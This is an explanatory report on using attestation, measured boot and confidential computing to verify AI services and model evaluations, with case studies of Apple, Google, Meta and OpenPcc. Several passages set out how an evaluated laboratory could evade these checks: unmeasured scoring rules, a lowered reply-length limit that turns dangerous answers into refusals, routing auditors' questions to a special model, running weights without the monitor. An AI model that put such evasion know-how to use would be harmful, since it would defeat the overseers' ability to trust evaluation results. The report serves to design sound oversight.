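new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means that the two values are joined end to end. The registers used for start-up return to zero only when the machine restarts. With three stages, the laboratory's machine computes:

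- R₁ = H(0 || H(firmware))
- R₂ = H(R₁ || H(bootloader))
- R₃ = H(R₂ || H(kernel))

As a toy example, suppose the hashes of the firmware, bootloader and kernel are 12, 45 and 83. For each component, the toy TPM multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the component's number and keeps the last two digits, where a real TPM would compute a hash. The register goes from 0 to 12, then to 29 (12 × 7 + 45 = 129), then to 86 (29 × 7 + 83 = 286).

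| What the machine loads | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine firmware, bootloader and kernel (12, 45, 83) | 12 | 29 | 86 |
| Altered bootloader (12, 46, 83) | 12 | 30 | 93 |
| Last two in the wrong order (12, 83, 45) | 12 | 67 | 14 |

The toy rule is easy to cheat. After loading the altered bootloader, the operator could load a fourth component with the number 35 and bring the register back to 86. With SHA-256, nobody could feasibly find such a component.

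Each stage records the next one's hash before running it. A malicious bootloader can record a false hash for the kernel, but its own hash is already in the register and it cannot remove it. No earlier stage measures the code that takes the first measurement, so that code is part of the root of trust.

The outsider cannot tell from the final value which components ran, so the machine also keeps an ordinary list of them with their hashes. The outsider applies the same rule to the listed hashes and checks that the result matches the final value. The list needs no special protection, because an edited list would give a different result.

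A register covers only what some stage measured. If the harness reads its scoring rules from a separate disk that no stage hashes, the laboratory can change the rules without changing the register. The register also stays the same if an attacker takes over a program after it has started.

### Remote attestation, step by step

1. The outsider sends the machine a long random number, called a nonce. Without it, the laboratory could replay a report saved on a day when it ran the genuine software.
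2. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce and the register values, using a private key that should never leave the chip.
3. The outsider checks the signature, then the certificate for the key that made it, then the certificate for the key that signed that certificate. The chain ends at the chip vendor's root key, which the outsider already has. The outsider also checks that the vendor has not revoked any of the certificates.
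4. The outsider compares the reported values with the expected ones.

The expected values must come from a source the outsider trusts. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, recommends that each party build the program and compare results. The compiler must give identical output for each party, and so must the tools that pack the program into an image, because the hardware measures the finished image.

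A genuine report could also come from a different machine than the one answering the benchmark questions. To prevent this, the attested software generates a key pair when it starts and has the hardware include the public key in the report. The outsider encrypts the questions with that key, so only the attested software can read them.

All of this assumes that the hardware's signing key stays secret, and researchers have extracted such keys from several products.

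### TPMs, protected virtual machines and GPUs

The same method works on different kinds of hardware, but each covers a different part of the system.

| Hardware | What it measures | Who certifies its key |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | The hashes that the start-up stages submit | The TPM's manufacturer |
| AMD SEV-SNP | The first contents of a virtual machine's memory | AMD |
| Intel TDX | The same, plus later components in four more registers | Intel |
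| NVIDIA H100 GPU | The GPU's firmware and settings | NVIDIA |

A TPM reports which software a computer started, but it does not stop the operator from reading or changing the computer's memory later. Cloud companies offer virtual TPMs, which are software. Microsoft says its version runs in a secure environment that no customer's virtual machine can reach, but customers have to trust Microsoft to keep that environment secure.

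With SEV-SNP and TDX, the processor also encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. Gloria Z notes that early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, whereas these newer ones can run ordinary applications. The processor measures the virtual machine's first contents, so the outsider no longer needs to trust the operator's own operating system. SEV-SNP records only that one launch value, so designers include the kernel's hash in the first contents or run a virtual TPM inside the protected machine to measure later stages.

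The CPU's report does not cover the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, software in the virtual machine collects evidence from both chips for the same nonce. The shared nonce shows that both reports are fresh but not that the chips are in the same computer, so the measured software must also check the GPU and set up an encrypted connection to it. The GPU's report does not identify the model, so if the outsider wants a hash of the weights, the measured software has to compute it.

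*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source AI service that combines reports from Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, so that users don't have to rely on one company that controls everything. Users must still trust both Intel and NVIDIA, because either could undermine the combined report by acting dishonestly.

Checking a report takes expertise, so some services delegate it. The AI company Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority, which Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* calls an independent attestation service. The service is independent of Cohere, but when the workload runs on Intel's TDX, Intel makes the chip, certifies its key and checks its report.

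### Keys that wait for an attestation

An outsider who receives a bad attestation can object, but the software has already started. A stricter design withholds something the software needs until the attestation passes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such a design for an AI company that wants to run its model on a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider read the weights.

1. The AI company encrypts the weights and stores them with the provider. A key management service holds the decryption key.
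2. The provider starts a TEE containing a loader, a program with no secrets in it. The loader generates a temporary key pair.
3. The loader sends the key service an attestation that includes the temporary public key.
4. The service checks the signature and the measurements. If they satisfy its rules, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the decryption key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

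The provider's computer relays these messages but cannot read the key. If somebody alters the loader, its measurement changes and the service refuses.

The protection depends on who controls the key service. The provider's own service is the most convenient, but the provider could bypass the rules, and anyone who takes over the AI company's administrator account could change them and decrypt the weights without an attestation. The company can run the service on its own machine, but then it has to write software that checks attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn is difficult. The company can also put the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves. The paper cites a RAND report that in effect requires this for models that need protection from the most capable states. This design is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

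When developers find a flaw in an old loader, they must also remove that loader from the approved list, or an attacker could start it and receive the key. Even if the list is up to date, an approved program can still do harm. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its design does not protect against an application that logs users' messages, a compromised key-release administrator or a physical attack.

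A regulator could use the same mechanism to tie a model to its monitor, by having the service release the weights only to an image that includes the monitor. But the laboratory trained the model and probably has an unencrypted copy that it could run without the monitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies or training inside a TEE from the start. An outsider would find it hard to confirm that the copies were destroyed, and training inside a TEE is a much larger project. The paper also recommends logging every key release. An overseer could see from that log when the protected copy was loaded, but not how many benchmarks the laboratory ran before shutting it down.

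### The keys leaked from MSI

Intel Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware before it runs. The manufacturer signs the firmware and burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset. Neither malware nor the manufacturer can change the fuses afterward.

In spring 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, which makes motherboards and laptops, and released a 1.5-terabyte archive of its data. According to Matrosov and Pagani of the firmware security company Binarly, the archive contained four private Boot Guard keys affecting 116 MSI devices and 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 products. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) had listed 166 products affected by the Boot Guard keys, but Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* also gives 116.

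Anyone with the leaked keys can sign altered firmware that Boot Guard will accept on those devices. Installing it takes physical access or high privileges, which are hard for a remote hacker to get but not for a dishonest operator. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code in it during the breach. Intel said on 8 May 2023 that it was investigating, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023).

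Binarly warned that revoking such keys could take years or be impossible by design. When Matrosov and Pagani rescanned their collection in 2025, they found that firmware released that year still used leaked Boot Guard keys, some from MSI and some from an earlier leak.

Measured boot would expose the altered firmware only if something that ran earlier in the start-up measured it. If the firmware takes the first measurement itself, an altered version can submit the genuine version's hash.

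### PKfail: test keys in finished products

UEFI secure boot has its own hierarchy of keys. The platform key, which normally belongs to the computer's manufacturer, is at the top and authorises the key exchange keys. Holders of the key exchange keys can change both the list of allowed signers and programs and the list of banned ones. Whoever has the private platform key can therefore decide what the machine will accept.

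AMI, a company that supplies firmware to computer makers, gave its customers sample platform keys for testing, with names that included "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". Manufacturers shipped them anyway, in 813 products according to Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024). The private half of one key had leaked, protected only by a passcode that researchers could crack. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), the leak went largely unnoticed until Binarly's researchers found it in January 2023. Binarly disclosed the wider problem in July 2024 and estimated that it affected around 10% of firmware.

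No step in the production process rejected the keys. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that the firmware checks signatures against its local list of keys but does not check whether those keys are fit for use. AMI said it had supplied the keys for development only. Its competitor Phoenix said every independent firmware supplier had at some time had a customer who failed to replace test keys. Fujitsu's affected products were data-centre servers.

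Unlike Boot Guard's fuses, a platform key can be replaced. Supermicro said its latest firmware had fixed the problem, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the key, but Intel said it no longer supported the listed products. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year.

A verifier using measured boot could have noticed a malicious bootloader signed with a test key, because the bootloader's hash would not have matched any expected value. But the CERT Coordination Center notes that many UEFI systems cannot report their measurements.

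### Replacing Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Since 2011, Windows computers have relied on the same few Microsoft certificates for secure boot. Microsoft (2025) lists three that expired in 2026. The certificate for updating the lists of allowed and banned software expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' bootloaders on 27 June, and the one for the Windows bootloader on 19 October. Four certificates issued in 2023 replace them.

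Computers without the new certificates still start. According to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026), they enter a "degraded security state" and cannot receive new protections for the start-up process, such as bans on newly discovered faulty bootloaders. Microsoft could therefore avoid disabling millions of PCs, but expiry did not revoke the old certificates, so a stolen 2011 key could still be used against machines that trust it.

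Microsoft's *Keeping the enterprise secure by default* (2026) describes the change on the company's own fleet of about 500,000 devices. Work began in 2024, and a pilot succeeded on 95% of around 35,000 devices. The full rollout began in February 2026 and reached 86% of devices after 70 days and 97% by August. The roughly 15,000 remaining devices included meeting-room computers and virtual machines.

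Microsoft had trouble deploying the Secure Boot update even though it has better access than most organisations to the engineers who wrote it. Collins (2026) reported in July, in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, that Microsoft had stopped the update on some PCs where it failed, and that some older PCs might never be able to install it. In the cloud, customers had to recreate protected Linux virtual machines that had the old certificates, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot certificate updates for Linux on Azure virtual machines* (2026).

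Installing the new certificates also affects attestation, because UEFI firmware records its lists of trusted keys in a TPM register, and changing the lists changes the register's value. A verifier who checks that register has to accept both the old and new values during the transition, or they will reject machines whose owners have done nothing wrong.

Microsoft had years to prepare for this replacement. If a root key were stolen or a signature algorithm broken, the same work would have to happen much faster. Another replacement is already foreseeable, because the recommended format for platform keys is RSA-2048, which a large enough quantum computer could break.

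## Apple Private Cloud Compute: logs and attestation combined in an AI service

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones and computers, runs small tasks on the device and sends larger ones to servers called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Before sending anything, the device requires a signed measurement of the server's software (attestation) and checks that the measurement is in a public transparency log. Ordinary customers have used the service since 2024.

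PCC cannot protect requests the way an encrypted messaging service does. Apple's June 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains that a messaging company can pass on messages it cannot read, but a model has to read a request to answer it. Many requests are personal. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that even summarising an email uses PCC. The device decides which tasks to send without telling the user, and it has no setting to keep them all local.

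### How a request reaches a server

1. The phone proves to an Apple identity service that it may use PCC and gets a long-lived token. Apple signs the token without seeing its contents, so it can later recognise its own signature but cannot tell which phone received it.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant to authorise a single request.
3. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, offers the phone a group of servers that are probably free. Apple calls each server a node.
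4. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation, and looks for the attested measurements in the log. It rejects any node that fails.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining nodes can decrypt it.
6. The encrypted request and a one-time token travel through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Apple's servers see the token but not the address.
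7. A gateway checks the one-time token. A node then decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The relay hides the user only if its operator and Apple do not combine their information. A phone will not send data to a node whose software is not in the log, so Apple cannot put a new version into service without leaving a public record. This makes the log more effective than it was for the 1.1.1.1 certificates, which many programs would have accepted without a log entry.

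### Apple's five requirements in an oversight service

Apple set five requirements for PCC. Most of them would also suit a service that runs evaluations, with some changes.

| Requirement | What PCC does | What an evaluation service could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Nodes delete each request after answering, and lose the keys to their stored data at every restart | Delete secret questions and model weights, but release the score and a hash of the transcript |
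| Enforceable guarantees | Load balancers and other outside equipment never receive the decryption keys | Score the replies inside the attested software and not on the laboratory's own server |
| No privileged run-time access | Nodes have no remote login or debugger | Stop laboratory staff from changing the harness during a run |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can steer a chosen user's requests to a chosen node | Stop the laboratory from sending the auditor's questions to a special model |
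| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software that the nodes attest to | Publish the exact harness, preferably before the test |

During an outage, cloud engineers normally log in to live servers with wide powers, and might copy users' data by accident. Criminals try to steal those engineers' passwords to get the same access. Apple left the login tools out of PCC, along with any general-purpose logging. The only log records that can leave a node are of types that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. A node also runs only code on a list that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running.

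Under the same restrictions, a laboratory engineer could not adjust a scoring rule after seeing the first hundred replies. But if the run crashed, the engineer also could not look inside the machine to find out why. The laboratory would have to release a new version of the software with more detailed reporting, add it to the transparency log and start the run again.

Apple assumes that somebody may eventually break into a node, perhaps by tampering with the hardware. The goal of non-targetability is to prevent such an attacker from choosing whose requests to read. The load balancer has no information about who sent a request, so it cannot direct one person's requests to the compromised node. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called this an interesting idea that nobody had applied to machine learning before, and noted that it also limits the damage from hardware that leaks data.

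Suppose PCC had 10,000 nodes, an attacker controlled one of them, and each request went to a random node. Someone who sent 50 requests would have a 0.5% chance of reaching the bad node at least once. The attacker would need to control about 138 nodes to have an even chance of intercepting at least one of the 50 requests. The real odds are somewhat worse for the user, because several nodes can decrypt each request.

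Apple tries to make it hard to compromise that many machines. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.

In an evaluation, the auditor would be the target. If the auditor's questions arrived through a relay, with the same kind of token as customers' requests, the provider's load balancer could not identify them and send them to a special model. The software on the node would still read the questions and could recognise a well-known benchmark, but the code to do so would have to be in the software image that outsiders can inspect.

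Anonymity is less useful for other kinds of oversight. A monitor that detects misuse usually has to report which account was responsible, and an inspector who receives a report on computing use needs to know which data centre it came from.

### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release, including the operating system and applications. It can wait up to 90 days after the release enters the log, so phones may trust a version for that long before anyone outside Apple can examine it. This delay may be tolerable for a private assistant, since researchers can still expose a bad version later. A regulator would need the harness image before deciding whether to allow a model's release.

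Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* introduced a virtual research environment in October 2024. The environment runs the node software, with small changes to the start-up process and kernel, on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can check that the log is consistent, download a release, start and modify it, and send requests to demonstration models. They can learn a lot about how a release behaves, but they are examining a copy on their own computer, not a machine that serves customers.

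Apple also released the source code of some components, under a licence that limits its use. These include the code that creates and checks attestations, the part of the phone's software that enforces the transparency log check, and a filter that controls which log messages leave a node. The released code covers many of the security mechanisms but only a fraction of the whole system.

Apple pays for reports of security flaws in PCC. Its highest reward is $1 million, for a remote attack that runs any code with any privileges. It offers up to $250,000 for a remote attack that gains access to a user's request data outside the protected system, up to $100,000 for running code that the attestation does not cover, and up to $50,000 for finding an accidental disclosure caused by a configuration error.

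### Tokens that worked more than once

Dittmar and colleagues examined the PCC software on Macs and iPhones. They confirmed that the devices use the protocol Apple describes, but found that token handling differed from the documentation. The service accepted the same one-time token two to five times. It also accepted a mixture of tokens from two different Macs, although Apple had documented a check that the tokens belonged together. An extra value stored with each one-time token could be used to link requests from the same device. Apple reduces this last risk by giving the necessary values only to the node that processes the request.

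These faults affect access control and anonymity, and none of them let the researchers read another person's requests. Another fault is more relevant to verification. Apple's published source code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but the live service accepted tokens without a valid signature, so anyone relying on the source code would have been wrong about what the service did. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the check exists but is apparently switched off.

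A setting might explain the difference. *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks changes to technology companies' documents, dates a large revision of Apple's security guide to 7 July 2026. The list of topics that ConductAtlas captured includes properties that Apple can configure while nodes are running. A harness that kept its scoring rules on an unmeasured disk would be open to the same kind of change.

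Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before publication. According to their conference slides of 30 June 2026, Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

They also sent PCC more than 40,000 requests, mostly benchmark questions, and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with nodes deleting their data, but also with a service that secretly stores every request and never uses the copies.

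### Builds that nobody outside Apple can reproduce

Researchers can use Apple's published images to check whether a node runs the same file they have, but not whether that file was built from the published source. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds and that Apple strips the files of symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables. Without symbols, a compiled program is much harder to understand.

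This had not changed by November 2026, when *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) again listed the lack of reproducible builds as a limit on checking PCC. Apple promised more published files and research tools that year, but not reproducible builds. Outside reviewers also lack the source code for many components, so they have to work through machine instructions, which takes longer and makes a well-hidden fault easier to miss.

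### Google's models and machines

Apple and Google said in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). They also said that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and PCC. Five months later, PCC expanded into Google's data centres.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on 8 June 2026, describes the new arrangement. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and work in which the model uses other software, run on Google Cloud. The machines there have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. Other tasks still run on Apple's chips. Apple devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs.

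Apple does not rely on TDX alone to keep Google's host software out, partly because side channels can leak information through things like timing or patterns of memory use. It therefore counts everything from the firmware and Google's host system to the application as part of the trusted computing base, and says its rules on transparency and privileged access cover all of it. It also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the PCC fleet, to make it harder to add an altered one unnoticed.

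For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors' roots of trust. An attacker would have to defeat both to forge a complete report. This makes forgery harder than on PCC's original hardware, which relies on Apple's root of trust alone. But the new arrangement also adds companies whose mistakes could harm users. The request is unencrypted inside both the processor and the GPU, so a serious flaw in either might expose it. Husain and Nguyen also see both the added protection and the added risk.

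PCC on Google Cloud did not have all its protections at the start. Apple said it would add the rest gradually during a summer preview, but did not list them. A regulator could not accept an evaluation on those terms, because the result would depend on which protections were active on the day of the test.

Apple promised to publish all the software for the Google machines and to give researchers access to live nodes in a special research mode, which would be more access than the virtual environment provides. Apple also planned to update its security guide later in 2026. The guide's topics, as captured on 7 July, do not include a chapter on Google Cloud.

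PCC has grown to generate images and speech, describe recordings from home security cameras, and run agents that call on tools across several nodes. One kind of agent keeps limited information between requests, so "stateless" no longer means that every request starts from nothing. Nodes also check other nodes' attestations on the phone's behalf, so the phone depends on the first node's software to reject a bad node further along.

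### What approved software can still do

In September 2026, Apple introduced a camera mode for photographs that people may need to rely on as evidence. The phone's camera sensor signs the raw image, and PCC verifies the signature, converts the image to a JPEG and has the result signed. PCC is usually used to keep data confidential, but here it protects the integrity of the image. An attested harness might sign a benchmark score in much the same way.

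Husain and Nguyen asked whether such a service could secretly learn from the photographs. They built a small imitation of it, without using Apple's servers, and wrote two versions of the image-processing program. One only processed the photo, while the other also calculated a gradient, the numbers a training program uses to adjust a model, and stored part of it.

Both programs were in the test log, passed the client's attestation and log checks, and returned identical JPEGs for all 27 test photographs. The second program kept about 48 kilobytes per photo. For a single image and a simple network like the one the researchers used, part of the gradient is the image multiplied by one number, so they could recover almost perfectly the 64-by-64-pixel version that the network had received. When they removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it.

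The experiment does not show that Apple does this. Its outcome follows from the set-up, because the researchers approved the bad program themselves. In PCC, people could examine the published image and might notice the extra code. The stored data would also have to leave the node before a restart made it unreadable, and Apple restricts what can leave. The experiment does show that the phone's check is only as reliable as someone's earlier review of the software. Husain and Nguyen trace this point to a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz, who argued that attestation certifies which program is running, not how it behaves.

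Husain and Nguyen recommend an explicit ban on learning from the photos, a ban on unaudited permanent storage and outgoing connections, and independent reviews of what the software is allowed to do. These measures would also help in an evaluation service. Confirming that a harness can send out only a score and a hash is easier than finding every harmful thing it might do with the questions.

### Apple in every role

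When the service runs on Apple's own hardware, Apple designs the chip, certifies its keys, writes the software, runs the servers and keeps the log. It also writes the phone software that checks all of this. *OpenPcc* objects that the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party, so a flaw or a compromised insider at Apple has no remedy that an outsider can verify.

PCC still gives good protection against a curious administrator or a thief with an administrator's password, because neither can log in to a node. It also makes some misconduct by Apple itself risky. To run a version that stored everyone's requests, Apple would have to put it in the log and publish it within 90 days, or phones would not use it.

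Apple could get around this in several ways, some easier to detect than others. It could change the check on the phone, but researchers also examine phone updates. It could hide a fault in a large compiled program and hope nobody found it. It could show different logs to different people, who would discover the differences if they compared copies. It could also issue a false certificate for a key that does not belong to a genuine node, which would be the hardest to detect. The outside observer who monitors how Apple prepares its nodes offers some protection, but users have to trust that observer too.

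This is probably enough for most customers, who worry about hackers and snooping staff. A government that suspected Apple would need a root of trust that Apple did not control. The machines at Google partly meet that need, since Apple does not run them or make their chips, but Apple still decides which software its phones will accept.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google has a similar service for its Pixel phones and hired the security company NCC Group to review it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the review, which took 100 person-days. Requests pass through protected virtual machines on ordinary processors to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google says administrators cannot access the programs running there.

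A Pixel phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. Google's internal key store uses the matching private key only for servers that another internal system, Borg Prime, has approved after checking their attestations. The phone does not check the attestations itself, so the user has to trust Google's account of that check.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that no single insider should be able to extract users' data, but that Google as a whole could by making Borg Prime approve a modified server. They consider this unavoidable because whoever builds the chip could add a hidden way to extract the data. That is true of the TPU, but it doesn't justify leaving the attestation check to Borg Prime. Apple's phones do the check themselves, using code that outsiders can study.

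NCC Group's review did not cover the AMD-based platform that protects the virtual machines. It found a timing weakness in the relay that might reveal who sent a request under particular conditions. NCC Group rated the weakness hard to exploit, and Google said the mixed traffic of many users makes such an attack difficult. In November 2025, Google published the hashes of its server programs but not yet the programs, so an outsider could tell that a program had changed but not what the program did. Google planned to let experts inspect both the programs and the attestations in later releases.

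In theory, cryptography could remove the need to trust whoever builds the chip. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Anderson and colleagues estimate that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks such methods can handle. *OpenPcc* cites one system that produced about 0.2 tokens per second.

### OpenPcc on ordinary hardware

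OpenPcc, the academic service built on Intel and NVIDIA chips, uses only hardware that anyone can buy. Outsiders can also rebuild its software and compare measurements, which they cannot do with PCC.

The researchers ran a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on one NVIDIA H100 and compared OpenPcc with the same service without protection. They tested 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The median delay before the first token rose by 6.73%, and the median loss of output speed was 3.78%. The delay increased most for very short requests, by up to 28.9%, because they gave the GPU so little work that fixed overhead made up a larger share of the delay. A full attestation took about two seconds, but a client could reuse the result for five minutes.

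The slowdown would be acceptable for most evaluations, where nobody needs an instant reply. The result may not hold for the largest models, which need many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

OpenPcc also concentrates trust in Intel, even though its hardware comes from two vendors. Intel Trust Authority, the service that Cohere uses, checks the evidence from both chips, so a dishonest Intel could vouch for a false GPU as well as a false processor. The prototype's client also accepts a processor that Intel's service has marked as out of date, which may mean that the processor has a known security flaw.

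## WhatsApp Private Processing: what an audit and a protocol flaw showed

Meta cannot read encrypted WhatsApp messages, so it built Private Processing, which runs an AI model inside TEEs to summarise them. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced the system that April and says its use must be optional. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta is extending the system to its AI glasses.

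Like Apple's service, Private Processing uses a relay to hide users' identities, keeps no messages after answering and accepts only logged software. The two services differ mainly in who supplies the parts.

### Outside chips and an outside log

In Apple's original design, Apple made the chips, certified their keys and kept the log. Meta uses NVIDIA H100 GPUs and AMD processors with SEV-SNP, which other companies can also buy. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare maintains the log of approved software and Fastly runs the relay.

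The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root keys and Cloudflare's public key. Before sending any messages, it checks that an AMD chip signed the server's attestation and that Cloudflare signed a proof that the measurement is in the log. Meta cannot produce either signature itself. To run different software unnoticed, it would need a dishonest partner, a stolen key, a flaw in the checks or an altered app.

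The app checks only the first protected virtual machine it reaches. That machine checks two others, one that runs the model and one that screens its output. Meta planned to publish the images of these machines, but it shows private files, such as the weights of its own models, only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired two security companies to examine the system before launch. Heise's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings by NCC Group and 28 by Trail of Bits. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trail of Bits audit, in which six consultants did 12 person-weeks of work during February 2025. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they assumed that attackers might be Meta employees with physical access to the servers. They did not attempt physical attacks or review Fastly's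 relay, Cloudflare's monitor or the chip vendors' firmware.

Hess and colleagues saw no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards. But they rated eight of their 28 findings high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four, including two of the high-severity problems. The eight it left open were all low or informational, and it gave a reason for each.

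### Measurement completeness

In several of the serious findings, the measurement or the checks on it omitted something that affected the server's behaviour, so the behaviour could change while the attestation stayed valid. A measurement is complete only if it covers everything that can change what the software does.

| What the checks missed | What could have gone wrong | How Meta fixed it |
|---|---|---|
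| Environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts | An insider could have made the server load malicious code | The server accepts only certain variables, with short values in plain characters |
| Hardware tables, which tell a virtual machine what devices it has | A false device could have gained access to protected memory | The launch measurement includes a hash of the expected tables |
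| The true firmware version | Compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version | The app compares the version with a certificate signed by AMD |
| The GPU's attestation | The server could have sent messages to a GPU that was not properly protected | The server checks the GPU before starting the main program |

In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Trail of Bits (2026) advises developers to measure all data that a TEE loads or treat it as hostile. Meta measured the hardware tables and treated the environment variables as hostile by restricting their values. Measuring a setting gives stronger evidence, but every change then produces a new hash that the log and the app must accept. Restricting a setting is more convenient, but outsiders have to trust the rule for which values are harmless.

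A benchmark harness has many such settings. Suppose that the laboratory's harness reads the maximum reply length from an environment variable and counts an incomplete reply as a refusal. The laboratory could then make dangerous answers count as refusals by lowering the limit, without changing the harness's hash. For an evaluation, the limit has to be included in the measurement or in the signed result, because restricting the variable to ordinary numbers would still allow a misleadingly low one.

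The auditors also found that Meta's hashes of private files did not preserve the file structure, which is a case of the model-hashing problem that Gloria Z describes. The report describes this as fixed in its opening summary but as unresolved in its detailed list. Meta replied that private files cannot make the server run unmeasured code. This assurance matters most for confidentiality, but an evaluator also needs to know exactly which model ran.

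In another case, the check on private files could fail without stopping the server. Trail of Bits thinks "negative testing" (deliberately supplying bad inputs or breaking components) would have caught many of the problems. A regulator could ask for the same kind of test before relying on a harness. Someone would change one question or setting and confirm that the outsider's check then fails.

### Which chip, and which source code

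The app originally accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip of the right kind, whether or not Meta owned it. Someone who extracted the signing key from one such chip might have been able to impersonate Meta's servers. Meta now records each machine's identity when it joins the service and publishes a hash of the chip's certificate in a Cloudflare log. Outsiders can check the log for chips known to be compromised, but it doesn't show whether somebody tampered with a chip before Meta enrolled it. The auditors recommended custody records and tamper-evident servers.

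The other partly fixed problem is that outsiders cannot fully reproduce the server images from public source code, as with Apple's. Meta now runs the model on vLLM, an open-source program, and tracks the exact version of each component. This helps Meta's own staff more than outside reviewers. The auditors also asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and publishing it.

Approvals in the log originally never expired, so the app would have kept trusting old images after someone found a flaw in them. Approvals for server images now last three weeks.

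### A genuine machine at the wrong end of the connection

One high-severity finding was that the server's attestation contained nothing specific to the current connection. Anyone who had broken into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys and reused them indefinitely. Meta then included a nonce from the app in every attestation, and Trail of Bits marked the problem as resolved.

A nonce shows that a report is recent, but not that it came from the machine at the other end of the connection. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, begins with a handshake in which the two computers agree on secret keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation to this exchange. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) showed in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* that a client using attested TLS could check a report from a genuine machine and still end up connected to a different one.

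TLS creates its keys in stages. The two computers first agree on a shared secret. They use it to derive keys that protect the rest of the handshake and, at the end, keys that encrypt the user's data. The client can be sure who receives the data only if the attestation report is tied to the keys that encrypt it. But when attestation takes place during the handshake, the machine sends its report before those keys exist.

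Designers had therefore tied the report to something available earlier. Sardar and colleagues tested seven such bindings:

- the client's ordinary TLS nonce
- a separate nonce for the attestation
- a value that both computers derive early in the handshake
- the server's public key
- three combinations of the last three

They modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks, and none prevented the substitution. ESORICS, a European computer security conference, accepted the paper.

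How much an attacker needs depends on the binding. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker must also get the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE. The encrypted questions in the benchmark example depended on the same kind of secret.

People disagree about how likely such a leak is. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal to certify which organisation a machine belongs to, assumes that only a physical attack could expose the key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) argues that faulty software or poor random numbers could also expose it. A laboratory that runs the machines has more opportunities than a remote hacker to cause or exploit such a failure, so a regulator should not rely on this key alone.

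### Who has fixed the flaw

NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, lists only Cocos AI, a system for running AI on protected hardware, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. It does not mention WhatsApp. The researchers based their conclusion that other products share the weakness on their own analysis and other companies' advisories. They say they took no real data from any system.

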